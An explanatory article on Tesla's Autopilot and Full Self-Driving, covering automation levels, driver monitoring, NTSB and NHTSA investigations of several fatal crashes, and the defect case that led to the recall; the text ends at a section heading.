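# Defects in Tesla Autopilot and How Car Makers Report Crashes

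## What is Autopilot, and who is driving when it is on?

Autopilot is a driver assistance package that Tesla, the American electric car maker, has offered since the mid-2010s. It keeps a car in its lane and holds a set speed or a set distance behind the vehicle ahead. The driver stays responsible throughout, even for the steering and braking that the software is doing. People have died in crashes with Autopilot on. US regulators opened a defect case and Tesla issued a recall, and people have since argued about whether the recall worked and how much of the crash data anyone outside Tesla should see. Much of that argument concerns how Tesla splits the work between software and driver, and what happens when the driver stops doing their part.

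### The levels of automation

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that SAE International, an association of engineers, maintains for the vehicle industry. Its basic unit is the "dynamic driving task," which means steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and reacting to what happens on it. The standard sorts features into six levels by how much of that task they take over on a sustained basis. In a one-page chart, SAE International (2021) describes the levels in plain language, roughly as follows.

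| Level | What the feature does | What the person in the driver's seat must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or helps for a moment | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drive, and supervise constantly |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Drive, and supervise constantly |
| 3 | Drives, under limited conditions | Take over when the feature requests it |
| 4 | Drives, under limited conditions | Nothing while the feature is on |
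| 5 | Drives, under all conditions | Nothing while the feature is on |

The important distinction is between Level 2 and Level 3, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, makes the same distinction. NHTSA's web page for its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which requires named companies to report certain crashes, describes Level 2 systems as ones that require the driver "to remain fully engaged in the driving task at all times". Levels 3 to 5 are "automated driving systems", which the agency describes as still in development. Millions of vehicles, from most manufacturers, already have Level 2 systems.

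A level describes how driving is divided between the system and the human, not how well the system drives. Even if a Level 2 system carried someone across a city without a single correction, it would still be Level 2, because the maker has left the watching and reacting to the human. The driver stays responsible because nobody else has taken on the job of catching mistakes. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out that levels apply to features rather than cars, since a feature may be off or unavailable on a given trip.

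SAE International doesn't count warnings or momentary interventions, such as emergency braking, toward a car's level of automation, because they don't change the driver's role. A car at any level may have them. Tesla fits automatic emergency braking and collision warnings as standard, and they work whether or not Autopilot is on.

Each automation feature also has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its maker intends it for. According to *Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability*, Tesla designed Autosteer, the steering half of Autopilot, for highways with a center divider, clear lane markings and no cross traffic. Tesla's *Autosteer*, a 2026 chapter in the Irish edition of the Model 3 owner's manual, explains that on a residential road, or one without a center divider, the system caps its speed at 5 mph over the speed limit and shows a message.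 Because it keeps steering there, the driver is partly responsible for staying within the design domain.

### How Autopilot steers and brakes

Tesla's US support page, *Autopilot*, lists two features under that name. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control manages speed and following distance. Autosteer keeps the car in its lane, and whenever it is on, the cruise control is on too. Together they make a Level 2 system, while the cruise control alone is Level 1.

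On current cars, Autopilot senses the road with cameras that face forward, backward and to both sides. Pocket-lint says cars from 2014 to 2016 had a single camera plus radar and ultrasonic sensors, which detect nearby objects by sound. J.D. Power's *What is Tesla Full Self-Driving?* describes a later transition period, when the Model 3 and Model Y relied on cameras while the Model S and Model X still used radar. One product name therefore covers cars with different sensors, which is worth remembering when comparing crashes from different years.

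The software uses the camera images to identify lane markings, road edges and other vehicles. It usually tries to center the car between the markings, but if it can't find them, it may work out the lane from the vehicle ahead.

The car controls its speed separately from its steering. The driver picks a cruising speed and a following distance, which Tesla measures as the time the car would take to reach the rear bumper of the vehicle in front. On an open road, the car holds the chosen speed and slows for curves. Behind another vehicle, it slows and accelerates to keep the following distance, and comes to a full stop in heavy traffic if needed. If the software can't detect a speed limit, it holds the car to 45 mph. Autosteer is available between 18 and 85 mph, or below 18 mph if there is a vehicle at least five feet ahead.

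Several limits in the manual matter for anyone reading a crash report:

- Autosteer has limited steering and may not manage tight turns.
- At red lights and stop signs it only warns the driver, unless the car has a further feature that stops for them.
- While the driver presses the accelerator, the car will not brake for obstacles, even ones it has detected.
- Turning the steering wheel cancels Autosteer, but on one setting it leaves the cruise control running, so the car goes on managing its own speed after the driver has taken over the steering.

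Pressing the brake also cancels Autosteer. When the software can no longer steer, a chime sounds and a message appears, and the driver must take over immediately. However, the chime is not guaranteed to sound. A Level 3 system has to alert the driver when it needs them to take over, whereas the driver of a Level 2 system is supposed to notice the problem without an alert.

### Full Self-Driving, and what Tesla sells in late 2026

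Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Tesla's more capable package. Unlike Autosteer, which follows a lane, it follows a route. According to Tesla's US support page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, FSD changes lanes, picks forks in the road, makes left and right turns and steers around other vehicles on any type of road, including city streets. In the Australian Model 3 manual, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* explains that the car's computer builds a model of its surroundings from the cameras and runs neural networks on it to choose a path. FSD starts lane changes without asking the driver to confirm. It can also pull out of a parking space and park at the destination.

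Even so, it is a Level 2 system, like Autopilot. Tesla tells owners in the manual, "You are driving Model 3 at all times", and says on its US page that none of these features make the car fully autonomous or replace the driver.

For nearly seven years, Tesla included basic Autopilot on every car. In January 2026 it stopped doing so for new Model 3 and Model Y orders in North America, according to Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription* (2026). Edmunds' *Tesla Kills Autopilot in the United States* reports that new Teslas come with only Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, and that anyone who wants the car to keep its lane has to subscribe to FSD. The subscription costs $99 a month, according to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Subscriptions*. It turns a new American Tesla from a Level 1 car into a Level 2 car that also handles city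 streets. Cars that Tesla sold earlier still have Autosteer.

Tesla has also been changing the names. In *About Self-Driving*, a chapter of a US Model Y manual from late 2025, Tesla used the new name in the heading but still wrote of "Autopilot features" in the text. By August 2026, in the Canadian Model S edition of the chapter, Tesla was calling the whole suite "Self-Driving", including the plain cruise control. In Europe, by contrast, Tesla now sells FSD as "Tesla Assisted Driving". Lambert (2026) reported in October, in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, that the change came after Germany's transport ministry called the old name misleading. FSD's American name has not changed.

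Tesla is also building a driverless service, which is separate from the systems described above. Its Robotaxi service operates in parts of six US metropolitan areas, with no human supervising in some of them. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that Tesla now expects unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, and at first only for owners who put their cars into the Robotaxi fleet. The Cybercab is also a separate product. Klender (2026) reported in *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries* that Tesla put it on sale in November 2026 for $29,990, with a compulsory "Autonomy Subscription" of $299 a month.

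### Checking the driver, and why people supervise badly

If Autopilot relies on the driver for safety, something has to check that the driver is paying attention. The sensors and warnings that do this are generally called driver monitoring.

For years, Tesla checked whether drivers were paying attention only through the steering wheel. Autosteer measures torque, the turning force that a hand puts on the wheel, and if it detects too little, a message on the screen tells the driver to apply some. Cristovao, in *Tesla adds Driver Monitoring System, DMS to Model 3 and Model Y*, put the interval between checks at about 30 to 60 seconds, though it has varied. At 70 mph, a car travels about 0.6 to 1.2 miles in that time. Cristovao also noted that the system could warn an attentive driver whose hands were on the wheel but not pushing on it. Failing to warn an inattentive driver seems more serious,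 and this can happen because a person can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone.

Tesla later added a check that uses a driver-facing camera above the rear-view mirror. For Autosteer, Tesla writes that the system "may use" the camera to monitor hand position. With FSD on, the camera watches for a driver who repeatedly looks away or holds a phone, and the driver can't turn it off. The steering-wheel prompt is then a fallback for when the camera can't clearly see the driver's hands and arms.

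If the driver ignores the prompts, the screen flashes and then the car chimes repeatedly. The system then locks the driver out for the rest of the trip, and if the driver still doesn't steer, the car turns on its warning flashers and slows to a stop. Tesla calls each lockout a "strikeout" and suspends the feature for a week after five. But a strikeout lapses after three and a half days without another. Under those rules, a driver locked out once every four days would never have the feature suspended.

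All of this is meant to make drivers supervise the car, which people do poorly. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, an essay on how such features should work, gives two reasons. The first is reaction time, because a driver has to notice a problem, understand it and move, and a safe Level 2 feature has to leave time for that. At 70 mph a car travels about 103 feet every second, so a driver who needs two seconds to react travels about 205 feet before doing anything. If the system fails abruptly, close to an obstacle, even an alert driver may not have enough road left to avoid it.

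The second reason is boredom. Researchers have known since about 1950 that even trained operators have trouble attending to dull tasks. After watching automation behave well for a fairly short time, people come to trust it too much and respond more slowly when it goes wrong. The essay connects this to the "ironies of automation", an old idea in the study of human error that the machine takes over the routine work and leaves the person the rare, difficult moments, for which they are now less ready. Improving the system can therefore make supervision worse, because drivers stay alert when it errs every few minutes but come to expect no errors when it errs every few months. FSD is a good deal closer to the second case than early Autopilot was.

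The essay draws on general research on human attention and has no measurements of Tesla drivers, so it explains how a crash could happen but not how often one does. Tesla doesn't dispute the risk, and on its US page it tells FSD users, "Do not become complacent". The disagreement is over whether an instruction and chimes can do much to reduce complacency, or whether a car maker that can foresee it has to design the system to account for it.

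### Who can act when it goes wrong

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) both investigate these crashes. The NTSB picks particular crashes, reconstructs them, names a probable cause and issues recommendations to car makers, states or NHTSA. It can't order a recall or fine anyone, and recipients can decline its recommendations.

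NHTSA has the legal power, but it doesn't approve car models before they go on sale. Makers in the US certify their own compliance with federal standards, so most of NHTSA's work on a feature like Autopilot comes after the cars go on sale. Its central concept is the safety defect, a fault in a vehicle's design, construction or performance that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, which a car can have even if it meets every federal standard.

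NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, which the agency says has more than 90 staff, gathers complaints and other data and looks for patterns. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* lists four kinds of investigation. In one, the defect petition, the agency considers an outside request to look into a problem. The other three can follow one another in a single case.

Most cases begin with a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA sends the maker a letter demanding information. According to an old set of NHTSA training slides, the maker has six weeks to answer and the agency has four months to finish the evaluation. The agency can then close the case, see it settled by a recall, or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, a detailed technical study with another round of questions to the maker and a target of 12 months.

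The targets are optimistic. Auditors from the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General credited the defects office with improving its structure and data systems. But they also found that NHTSA routinely failed to finish on time in a sample of investigations from 2018 to 2021, Motor1 reported.

Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, NHTSA, exercising the powers of the Secretary of Transportation, must notify the maker immediately after it makes an initial decision that a vehicle has a defect. The maker can contest that decision. If NHTSA issues a final order, or the maker itself concludes that the defect exists, the maker must notify owners and, under *Remedies for defects and noncompliance*, remedy the vehicle for free. Makers usually recall vehicles before NHTSA issues an order. For a Tesla, the remedy is often a software update that the car downloads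 overnight, so the owner may not need to take it to a workshop.

The last stage is the recall query. NHTSA opens one when it has reason to doubt a recall, for instance because cars that already have the fix keep crashing in the same way. It then assesses whether the remedy was adequate, and if not, it can press the maker for another.

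## What happened in the best-documented fatal crashes?

Investigators have reconstructed, almost second by second, what the car and driver were doing in a few fatal Autopilot crashes. The NTSB did this for crashes in Williston, Florida; Mountain View, California; and Delray Beach, Florida. The best record of a crash in Key Largo, Florida, comes from a lawsuit. The most recent of these crashes happened in Katy, Texas, in June 2026, and the NTSB has not yet named its cause.

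The "probable cause" in an NTSB report may name several people and organizations, but the board doesn't assign fault or legal liability. Federal law bars people from using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages over the crash.

### Williston, Florida, May 7, 2016

Joshua Brown, 40, was driving his 2015 Model S east on US Highway 27A on a clear afternoon. The highway has two lanes each way, a wide median and a speed limit of 65 mph, but vehicles can cross it at intersections and private driveways. An oncoming truck pulling a refrigerated trailer turned left across Brown's lanes. The Tesla hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath, shearing off the car's roof and killing Brown. The car continued for about 910 feet, through two fences and into a utility pole, before it stopped in a front yard.

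The timeline in NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) comes from data that Tesla downloaded from the car. Brown raised his cruise speed to 74 mph at 4:34:21 p.m. and gave the car no further input. For the last 95 seconds, the cruise control detected no vehicle ahead. The car hit the trailer at 4:36:12.7. Neither Brown nor the car braked, and the steering barely moved.

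The highway comes over a crest about 1,132 feet before the intersection, so with the Tesla going 74 mph, Brown and the truck driver had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. A witness saw the Tesla come over the crest before the truck began its turn, so the truck was across the road for only part of that time. Still, the NTSB concluded that either driver had time to prevent the crash. The witness mentioned no sun glare and nothing blocking the view.

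The car had forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, and as far as investigators could tell both were on. Neither reacted, and nothing in the data indicates that the car detected the truck. Tesla had built these systems to recognize vehicles ahead in the same lane, whether slow, stopped or braking, and they could not handle a trailer crossing from the side. NHTSA surveyed a dozen makers and several suppliers, and none had designed emergency braking for crossing traffic in cars up to model year 2016. So the systems in the Williston crash did not malfunction, at least in the ordinary sense. But because they couldn't recognize crossing traffic, the driver's attention was the only protection on a road with crossings, and Brown was paying very little attention to the road.

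Brown used Autopilot for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip. The system detected his hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times and followed six of those messages with a chime. He always responded before the louder second chime. With the software in use at the time, a driver going faster than 45 mph could leave the wheel untouched for between one and five minutes before the first message, and could reset the process any number of times by touching the wheel.

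Nobody knows what Brown was doing instead of watching the road. Investigators found no sign that he was using a phone or laptop, though his phone and one of his laptops were too damaged for them to be certain. He was sober and apparently rested. The truck driver had marijuana in his blood, but the NTSB couldn't determine whether it had impaired him. The truck driver refused to talk to investigators, and the Florida Highway Patrol cited him for failing to yield.

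Tesla's manual told owners to use Autosteer only on "highways and limited-access roads", meaning roads that traffic can enter and leave only by ramps. US 27A is not a limited-access road, though one board member, Christopher Hart, said it was arguably a highway. The software did not restrict Brown's use of Autopilot to such roads. Earlier in the trip, he had the cruise control set to 70 mph for almost half an hour on an undivided two-lane road.

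The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It said Autopilot's "operational design" contributed to that overreliance by letting Brown disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. Hart agreed in a separate statement. He also thought carmakers had added automation because they could, without enough thought for the people using it, and that ordinary drivers might take the name "Autopilot" to mean they needn't pay attention.

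Four months after the crash, Tesla shortened the interval before the first warning to two or three minutes at highway speed. It also began locking drivers out of Autosteer for an hour, or until they restarted the car, after three rounds of warnings.

### Mountain View, California, March 23, 2018

Walter Huang, a 38-year-old software engineer at Apple, was driving his 2017 Model X to work on US Highway 101, where the speed limit was 65 mph. He was in the second lane from the left, a carpool lane. The leftmost lane splits off there as an exit to another highway. A "gore", a paved triangle that traffic isn't supposed to enter, separates the two lanes and widens until it meets the end of a concrete barrier. A crash attenuator, a steel cushion that crumples to absorb the energy of a collision, stood in front of the barrier.

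Huang had been using Autopilot continuously for almost 19 minutes and had set the cruise speed to 75 mph. In its 2020 report on the crash, the NTSB reconstructed the last ten seconds from the car's log:

- Until about 6 seconds before impact, the car was doing 64 to 66 mph, about 83 feet behind another vehicle.
- At 5.9 seconds, about 560 feet from the attenuator, Autosteer turned the steering wheel 5.6 degrees to the left, toward the gore. From then until impact it detected no force from the driver's hands.
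- At 3.9 seconds, 375 feet out, the car was fully inside the gore. With no vehicle in front of it any more, the cruise control began accelerating from 61.9 mph toward the 75 that Huang had chosen.
- The car hit the attenuator at 70.8 mph.

The car gave no collision warning and didn't brake. Huang neither braked nor steered. Bystanders pulled him out before the battery fire engulfed the car, and he died in a hospital that afternoon.

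In this crash, Autopilot made a steering error rather than failing at something it had never been able to do. The NTSB couldn't establish exactly why it steered left. The line on the right side of the gore had worn away in places, and the line on the left was clearer. Tesla's engineers surmised that the software had briefly lost track of the lane or had followed the stronger line on the left. The sun was low and slightly to the left of the camera's view, but investigators who drove the route a few days later could see the lines easily. The board attributed the error to limitations in the software that interprets the camera images.

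Autopilot had probably steered Huang toward the crash site before. His family and a friend told investigators that it had done so repeatedly, and four days before he died, he texted the friend that it had almost made him hit the median again that morning. In the car's logs, the NTSB found two episodes, on February 27 and March 19, in which Autosteer pulled left in what appeared to be the same area. Both times, the driver had his hands on the wheel and corrected the steering within two seconds.

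A strategy game was open on Huang's work phone on the day of the crash, and the phone's data use in the 11 and a half minutes before the crash was consistent with online play. Investigators couldn't tell whether he was holding the phone, and his wife said he never played while driving. The NTSB judged that the game had most likely distracted him, which seems right given that he did nothing as the car crossed more than 500 feet of empty pavement toward a barrier. Some people argue that Huang should have been watching at exactly that point because he knew of the fault better than almost anyone. Others argue that telling drivers to stay alert isn't much of a safeguard if a driver with this much warning still looked away.

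The system did little to regain the driver's attention. During that last stretch of Autopilot use, it gave him two visual warnings to put his hands on the wheel, one of which escalated to a chime. At his speed, and with a vehicle in front, it waited three minutes before the first warning. The collision systems weren't built to recognize an attenuator, and NHTSA's tests of such systems used only vehicles as targets, at speeds up to 45 mph.

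The NTSB concluded that Huang would most likely have lived if the state had repaired the attenuator, a crash cushion, in time. Eleven days before his crash, a Toyota Prius had hit it at more than 75 mph. The Prius driver survived, but the impact left the cushion useless. The California Highway Patrol didn't tell the state's transportation department about the damage. The department's workers noticed it on March 20 but hadn't scheduled a replacement by March 23, when Huang crashed.

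The board found that the probable cause was Autopilot steering the car into the gore "due to system limitations" and Huang failing to respond because he was distracted and relied too much on Autopilot. It found that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash, and that the highway patrol and the transportation department contributed to the severity of his injuries. In its probable cause for each Florida crash, the board listed the truck driver first.

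### Delray Beach, Florida, March 1, 2019

Almost three years after the Williston crash, another Tesla went under a trailer. Jeremy Banner, 50, was driving his 2018 Model 3 to work on US Highway 441 at 6:17 a.m., a few minutes before the first usable daylight. The road has two lanes each way, an earth median and a 55 mph limit, and 34 roads and private driveways meet it in the five miles around the crash site. A truck leaving a farm slowed at a stop sign but didn't stop, and began crossing Banner's side of the highway at about 11 mph.

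Banner turned on Autopilot only seconds before the crash. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, he turned on the cruise control at 69 mph, 12.3 seconds before impact, and Autosteer 2.4 seconds later, when he was roughly 1,000 feet from the truck's path. The car detected no force on the steering wheel in the last 7.7 seconds. It struck just behind the trailer's midpoint at 69 mph, and again the trailer took the roof off. The car coasted another 1,680 feet. The truck driver, who had felt only a push, called his company to report a hit-and-run.

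The truck driver said he had seen two cars coming and thought one had flickered its lights to let him go. The Tesla's log shows its low beams on, unchanged, for at least 45 seconds before impact, so the flicker didn't come from Banner's car. The farm's security video shows another car passing in front of the truck about four seconds before the crash, and the truck starting to cross only after that. That would have left Banner about 400 feet, which the NTSB thought was enough for an attentive driver to take evasive action.

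Autopilot's cameras detected the truck only inconsistently. Emergency braking required the camera and radar to detect the same object, which never happened. Tesla told the board that the car's warning and braking systems weren't designed for crossing traffic, or to prevent crashes at high speed. It also said that the driver's hands had been off the wheel for only about eight seconds, too short a time to trigger a steering-wheel warning. At 69 mph, the first warning would have come after about 25 seconds.

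The NTSB attributed Banner's inattention to overreliance on automation, as it had Brown's, but on much thinner evidence. In Williston, the board had 37 minutes of data in which the driver hardly touched the wheel. In Delray Beach, it had 7.7 seconds, and the sensor measured hands on the wheel, not where the driver was looking. Banner wasn't on a call or texting, and his wife described him as vigilant when he used Autopilot with her in the car. He certainly didn't react, but it is only a plausible inference that this was because he trusted Autopilot. The board itself called this only "likely" in its discussion, then dropped the qualifier from the probable cause.

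The board found that the probable cause of this crash was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Banner's failure to react. It found that Tesla contributed because Autopilot's design let Banner disengage from driving, and because the company failed to restrict the system to the conditions it was designed for. The board added that NHTSA had never developed a way to check that car makers build in such restrictions.

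### Key Largo, Florida, April 25, 2019

No NTSB report covers the crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured Dillon Angulo. The facts come mostly from the suit that Angulo and Benavides Leon's family brought against Tesla. In its order sending the case to trial, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the facts that neither side materially disputed. George McGee was a few miles from home, driving a Model S he had bought that year, when he came to a T-intersection on Card Sound Road. Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* reproduces the order's description of a "two-lane undivided rural road" with curves, unpaved shoulders and almost no lighting. People often walk on the road or stop beside it.

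It was about 9:15 p.m., according to the Miami Herald. McGee had turned Autopilot on before he reached the intersection. Tesla limited the cruise control to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee was doing 62 because he had pressed the accelerator, according to *Benavides v. Tesla*, a summary of the suit on the website CarComplaints. He told police what happened next: "I was driving, I dropped my phone, and looked down" (quoted in Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial*, 2025).

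A driver looking up could easily have seen that the road ended. CleanTechnica (2025) lists a stop sign, a flashing red light, four large red reflectors on the far side and a yellow sign with arrows pointing left and right. The car went through without slowing and hit the side of a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Benavides Leon and Angulo were standing next to the Tahoe. The impact threw Benavides Leon about 75 feet into the woods and left Angulo with broken bones and a brain injury.

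According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a case summary for law students, Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two people. If so, this failure differed from the one in Williston, where the car never registered the truck. Claims Journal's *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (2025) reported that the plaintiffs alleged McGee got no alert. The two sides also disputed what had happened to the car's data.

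Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, for being distracted and said the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology," Fortune (2025) reported. It also argued that no car in 2019 had technology that could have prevented the crash. Tesla's strongest point is that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which meant he had taken over both speed and braking.

The plaintiffs' lawyer conceded that McGee was negligent. According to Michigan Public (2025), he argued that Tesla let drivers behave this way because Autopilot worked on minor roads and stayed on when drivers showed signs of distraction. The jury found Tesla partly liable. Both sides can be right about the facts, but they disagree about whether a company that sells a driver assistance system has to plan for a driver who holds down the accelerator and looks at the floor.

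### What the crashes have in common

| Crash | Speed | Road | What the car did about the hazard | Hands-on warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston | 74 mph in a 65 zone | Divided highway with cross traffic | Never detected the truck | Seven messages, six with a chime |
| Mountain View | 71 mph in a 65 zone | Freeway | Steered toward the barrier and sped up | Two messages, one with a chime |
| Delray Beach | 69 mph in a 55 zone | Divided highway with cross traffic | Detected the truck inconsistently, didn't brake | None |
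| Key Largo | 62 mph, with cruise control capped at 45 | Undivided two-lane road | Reportedly detected the parked car, didn't stop | None, according to the plaintiffs |

The Florida crashes all happened on roads with cross traffic, which Tesla's manual told drivers to avoid when using Autosteer. The Mountain View crash happened on US 101, a limited-access freeway of the kind Autopilot was intended for, although Tesla also warned against using Autosteer where lane markings had faded. It is the only one of the four crashes in which Autopilot steered the car into danger. In the others, Autopilot kept the car in its lane, and the lane was blocked or came to an end.

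None of the four cars braked for what it was about to hit. The NTSB also investigated a crash in Culver City, California, in January 2018, in which nobody was hurt. A Tesla on Autopilot was following another vehicle in a carpool lane when that vehicle moved over to avoid a parked fire truck. The Tesla accelerated to 31 mph and hit the back of the truck. A collision warning came about half a second before impact, too late to help. The cruise control did much the same in Mountain View. When the vehicle in front moves away, the system speeds back up to the driver's chosen speed, even if something stationary lies ahead that the car hasn't recognized as an obstacle.

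Phones account for only some of these crashes. McGee admitted he was looking for his phone, and Huang was probably playing a game on his, but there is no evidence that Brown or Banner was using a phone at the time. Unfamiliar roads don't explain much either, since Huang and Banner were on their usual way to work and McGee was near home.

These few cases aren't enough to show how often such crashes happen, or whether drivers without Autopilot do better on the same roads. People have since died in crashes involving Ford's Level 2 system as well.

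### What the NTSB asked Tesla to do

After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other makers of Level 2 cars restrict these systems to the conditions they had designed them for (recommendation H-17-41) and find a better way to sense whether the driver is engaged (H-17-42). The board objected that a hand on the wheel doesn't show where the driver is looking. By 2017 Cadillac had announced a car with a small camera that tracked the driver's head.

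Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo all replied, and the NTSB rated their responses acceptable. Tesla never officially responded, though it sent the NTSB a diagram of its revised warning times. During the Mountain View investigation, it also argued against restricting Autopilot by road type, writing that such limits "are not applicable for Level 2 driver assist systems" because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them. On this view, Autopilot is safe on both divided and undivided roads if the driver stays attentive.

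This is consistent with how Level 2 divides the work, but it depends on drivers being attentive. Drivers in these crashes weren't, and the board regarded that as foreseeable. It also pointed out that the cars already had a good deal of information about the type of road they were on and used it to set speed limits and warning times, so Tesla could have used it to switch Autopilot off. In February 2020 the NTSB changed its rating of Tesla on both recommendations to "Open—Unacceptable Response".

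The two recommendations would have helped in different crashes. Restricting Autopilot to freeways would have kept it off in Williston, Delray Beach and Key Largo, but not in Mountain View. The drivers in those three crashes would have had to steer, though they might still not have been looking at the road. Better monitoring might have detected that Huang wasn't paying attention, and very likely would have detected it with Brown. For Banner, a timer on the steering wheel would have been useless at almost any setting. By then Tesla had cut the time before the first warning at his speed from minutes to about 25 seconds, and a United Nations rule for lane-keeping systems, which the NTSB cited for comparison, called for a warning after 15 seconds, but Banner had only 7.7 seconds. Only a system that detected within a second or two that he wasn't looking at the road, if he wasn't, could have helped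 him.

The NTSB had asked NHTSA to develop a way of verifying that carmakers restrict their systems. NHTSA replied that it had no current plans to do so and would use its powers if it found a trend of defects. In 2020 the NTSB called this approach "misguided" because it amounts to waiting for problems to occur. It asked NHTSA to determine whether Autopilot's limitations, and how easily drivers could misuse it, posed an unreasonable safety risk.

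### Katy, Texas, June 19, 2026

At about 8:03 on a Friday evening, a 2025 Model 3 drove straight through the end of a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and into a brick house. The crash killed Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. The driver, 44, had minor injuries. Unlike the earlier cars, this one had Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD.

The driver told the authorities that an automated driving system had been on, according to a Harris County Sheriff's Office statement quoted in World Auto Forum's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home*. Police also said he wasn't drunk and was cooperating.

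Three days after the crash, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, wrote on X that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator "all the way to 100%", had reached 73 mph, and still had his foot on the pedal after the crash, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The next day the sheriff's office said it had found no evidence of a mechanical malfunction and was still looking for the cause, according to ABC13's *No evidence of mechanical malfunction found after Tesla crash that killed grandmother* (2026).

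The NTSB has since confirmed the main part of Tesla's account. Its preliminary notice of July 15, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), reports that the driver had engaged FSD but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent, and that the car was going faster than 70 mph when it crashed. The street has a 30 mph limit and ends at a junction where traffic must turn right. Fortune (2026) took the findings as a sign that the software was not to blame.

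That is probably right, at least about the speed. It also means that the driver's statement and Tesla's don't fully contradict each other, since FSD was on and he did override it. The NTSB hasn't explained why he pressed the pedal, what the software was doing with the steering, or whether the car warned him. It says its findings may change, and it hasn't determined a probable cause. The findings may not be independent corroboration of Tesla's data, as the local news site Covering Katy called them, because Tesla is a party to the investigation and the notice doesn't specify how investigators read the car's data. In Williston, they could do so only with Tesla's help.

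Prosecutors charged the Katy driver with manslaughter on July 1, and no account published so far reports a conviction. As in the Key Largo crash, the driver's foot was on the accelerator while a Level 2 system was on. But McGee, the Key Largo driver, was holding a speed common on rural roads, whereas in Katy the pedal was on the floor in a residential street. Nothing published so far explains why the pedal was on the floor.

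NHTSA has opened a special crash investigation into the Katy crash. These investigations are detailed studies of single crashes, separate from the agency's defect investigations. Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home* reported in June 2026 that NHTSA had opened nearly 50 of them since 2016 into Tesla crashes in which a driver assistance system was suspected of being in use, with about two dozen reported deaths. Opening an investigation doesn't mean that NHTSA has found Tesla or anyone else at fault, and a case stays in the count even if investigators later conclude that the driver had overridden the system.

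## What defect did the US regulator find, and did the recall fix it?

By the summer of 2021, NHTSA knew of eleven crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit vehicles at emergency scenes, typically where police or firefighters were dealing with an earlier accident. One was the January 2018 crash in Culver City, where a Tesla hit a parked fire truck. On August 13, 2021, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE21-020. The agency had investigated Autopilot once before, after the Williston crash, and closed that case in January 2017 without identifying a defect. Its report on that case is best known for a disputed claim that crashes fell 40 percent after Tesla introduced Autosteer.

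Unlike the earlier case, the new one led Tesla to recall more than two million cars in December 2023. Within five months, NHTSA was investigating whether the recall had worked.

### Crashes at emergency scenes

During its investigation, NHTSA added six crashes to its list and dropped one, in Laguna Beach, because the vehicle the Tesla hit had been standing out of traffic with its lights off. The remaining 16 crashes injured 15 people and killed one. All 16 happened on controlled-access highways, the kind of road Tesla recommends for Autosteer, so the criticism that drivers were using Autopilot in the wrong place doesn't apply to them as it does to the Florida crashes.

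*Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (NHTSA, 2022) reports that, in the crashes with video, a driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds before impact, or about 820 feet at 70 mph. The collision warning went off just before impact in most of the crashes, and automatic emergency braking activated in about half. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact, which left the driver too little time to react.

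The agency had detailed data for eleven of the drivers, none of whom took evasive action between two and five seconds before the crash. The cars had registered hands on the steering wheel in all eleven cases, and Autopilot had prompted only two of the drivers to pay attention in the last five minutes. These drivers passed the only test Tesla applied to check that they were supervising the car, but they still drove into fire trucks and police cars.

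NHTSA then looked beyond emergency scenes and closely reviewed 191 crashes that had enough data. It excluded 85 because something else had caused the crash or there was too little evidence. In about half of the remaining 106, the driver intervened ineffectively or not at all. In about a quarter, the main factor seemed to be the use of Autopilot where the owner's manual warns of problems, such as on roads with cross traffic or in rain, snow or ice. Detailed logs existed for 43 of the 106, and in 37 of those the driver had hands on the wheel in the final second before the crash. That doesn't show the driver was holding the wheel earlier, since a startled driver may grab it at that moment. The emergency-scene data is better evidence because it covers a longer period before the crash.

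On June 8, 2022, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002. By then the agency had widened its investigation beyond crashes involving fire trucks to whether Autopilot's design made drivers worse at supervising it.

### What NHTSA made of 956 crashes

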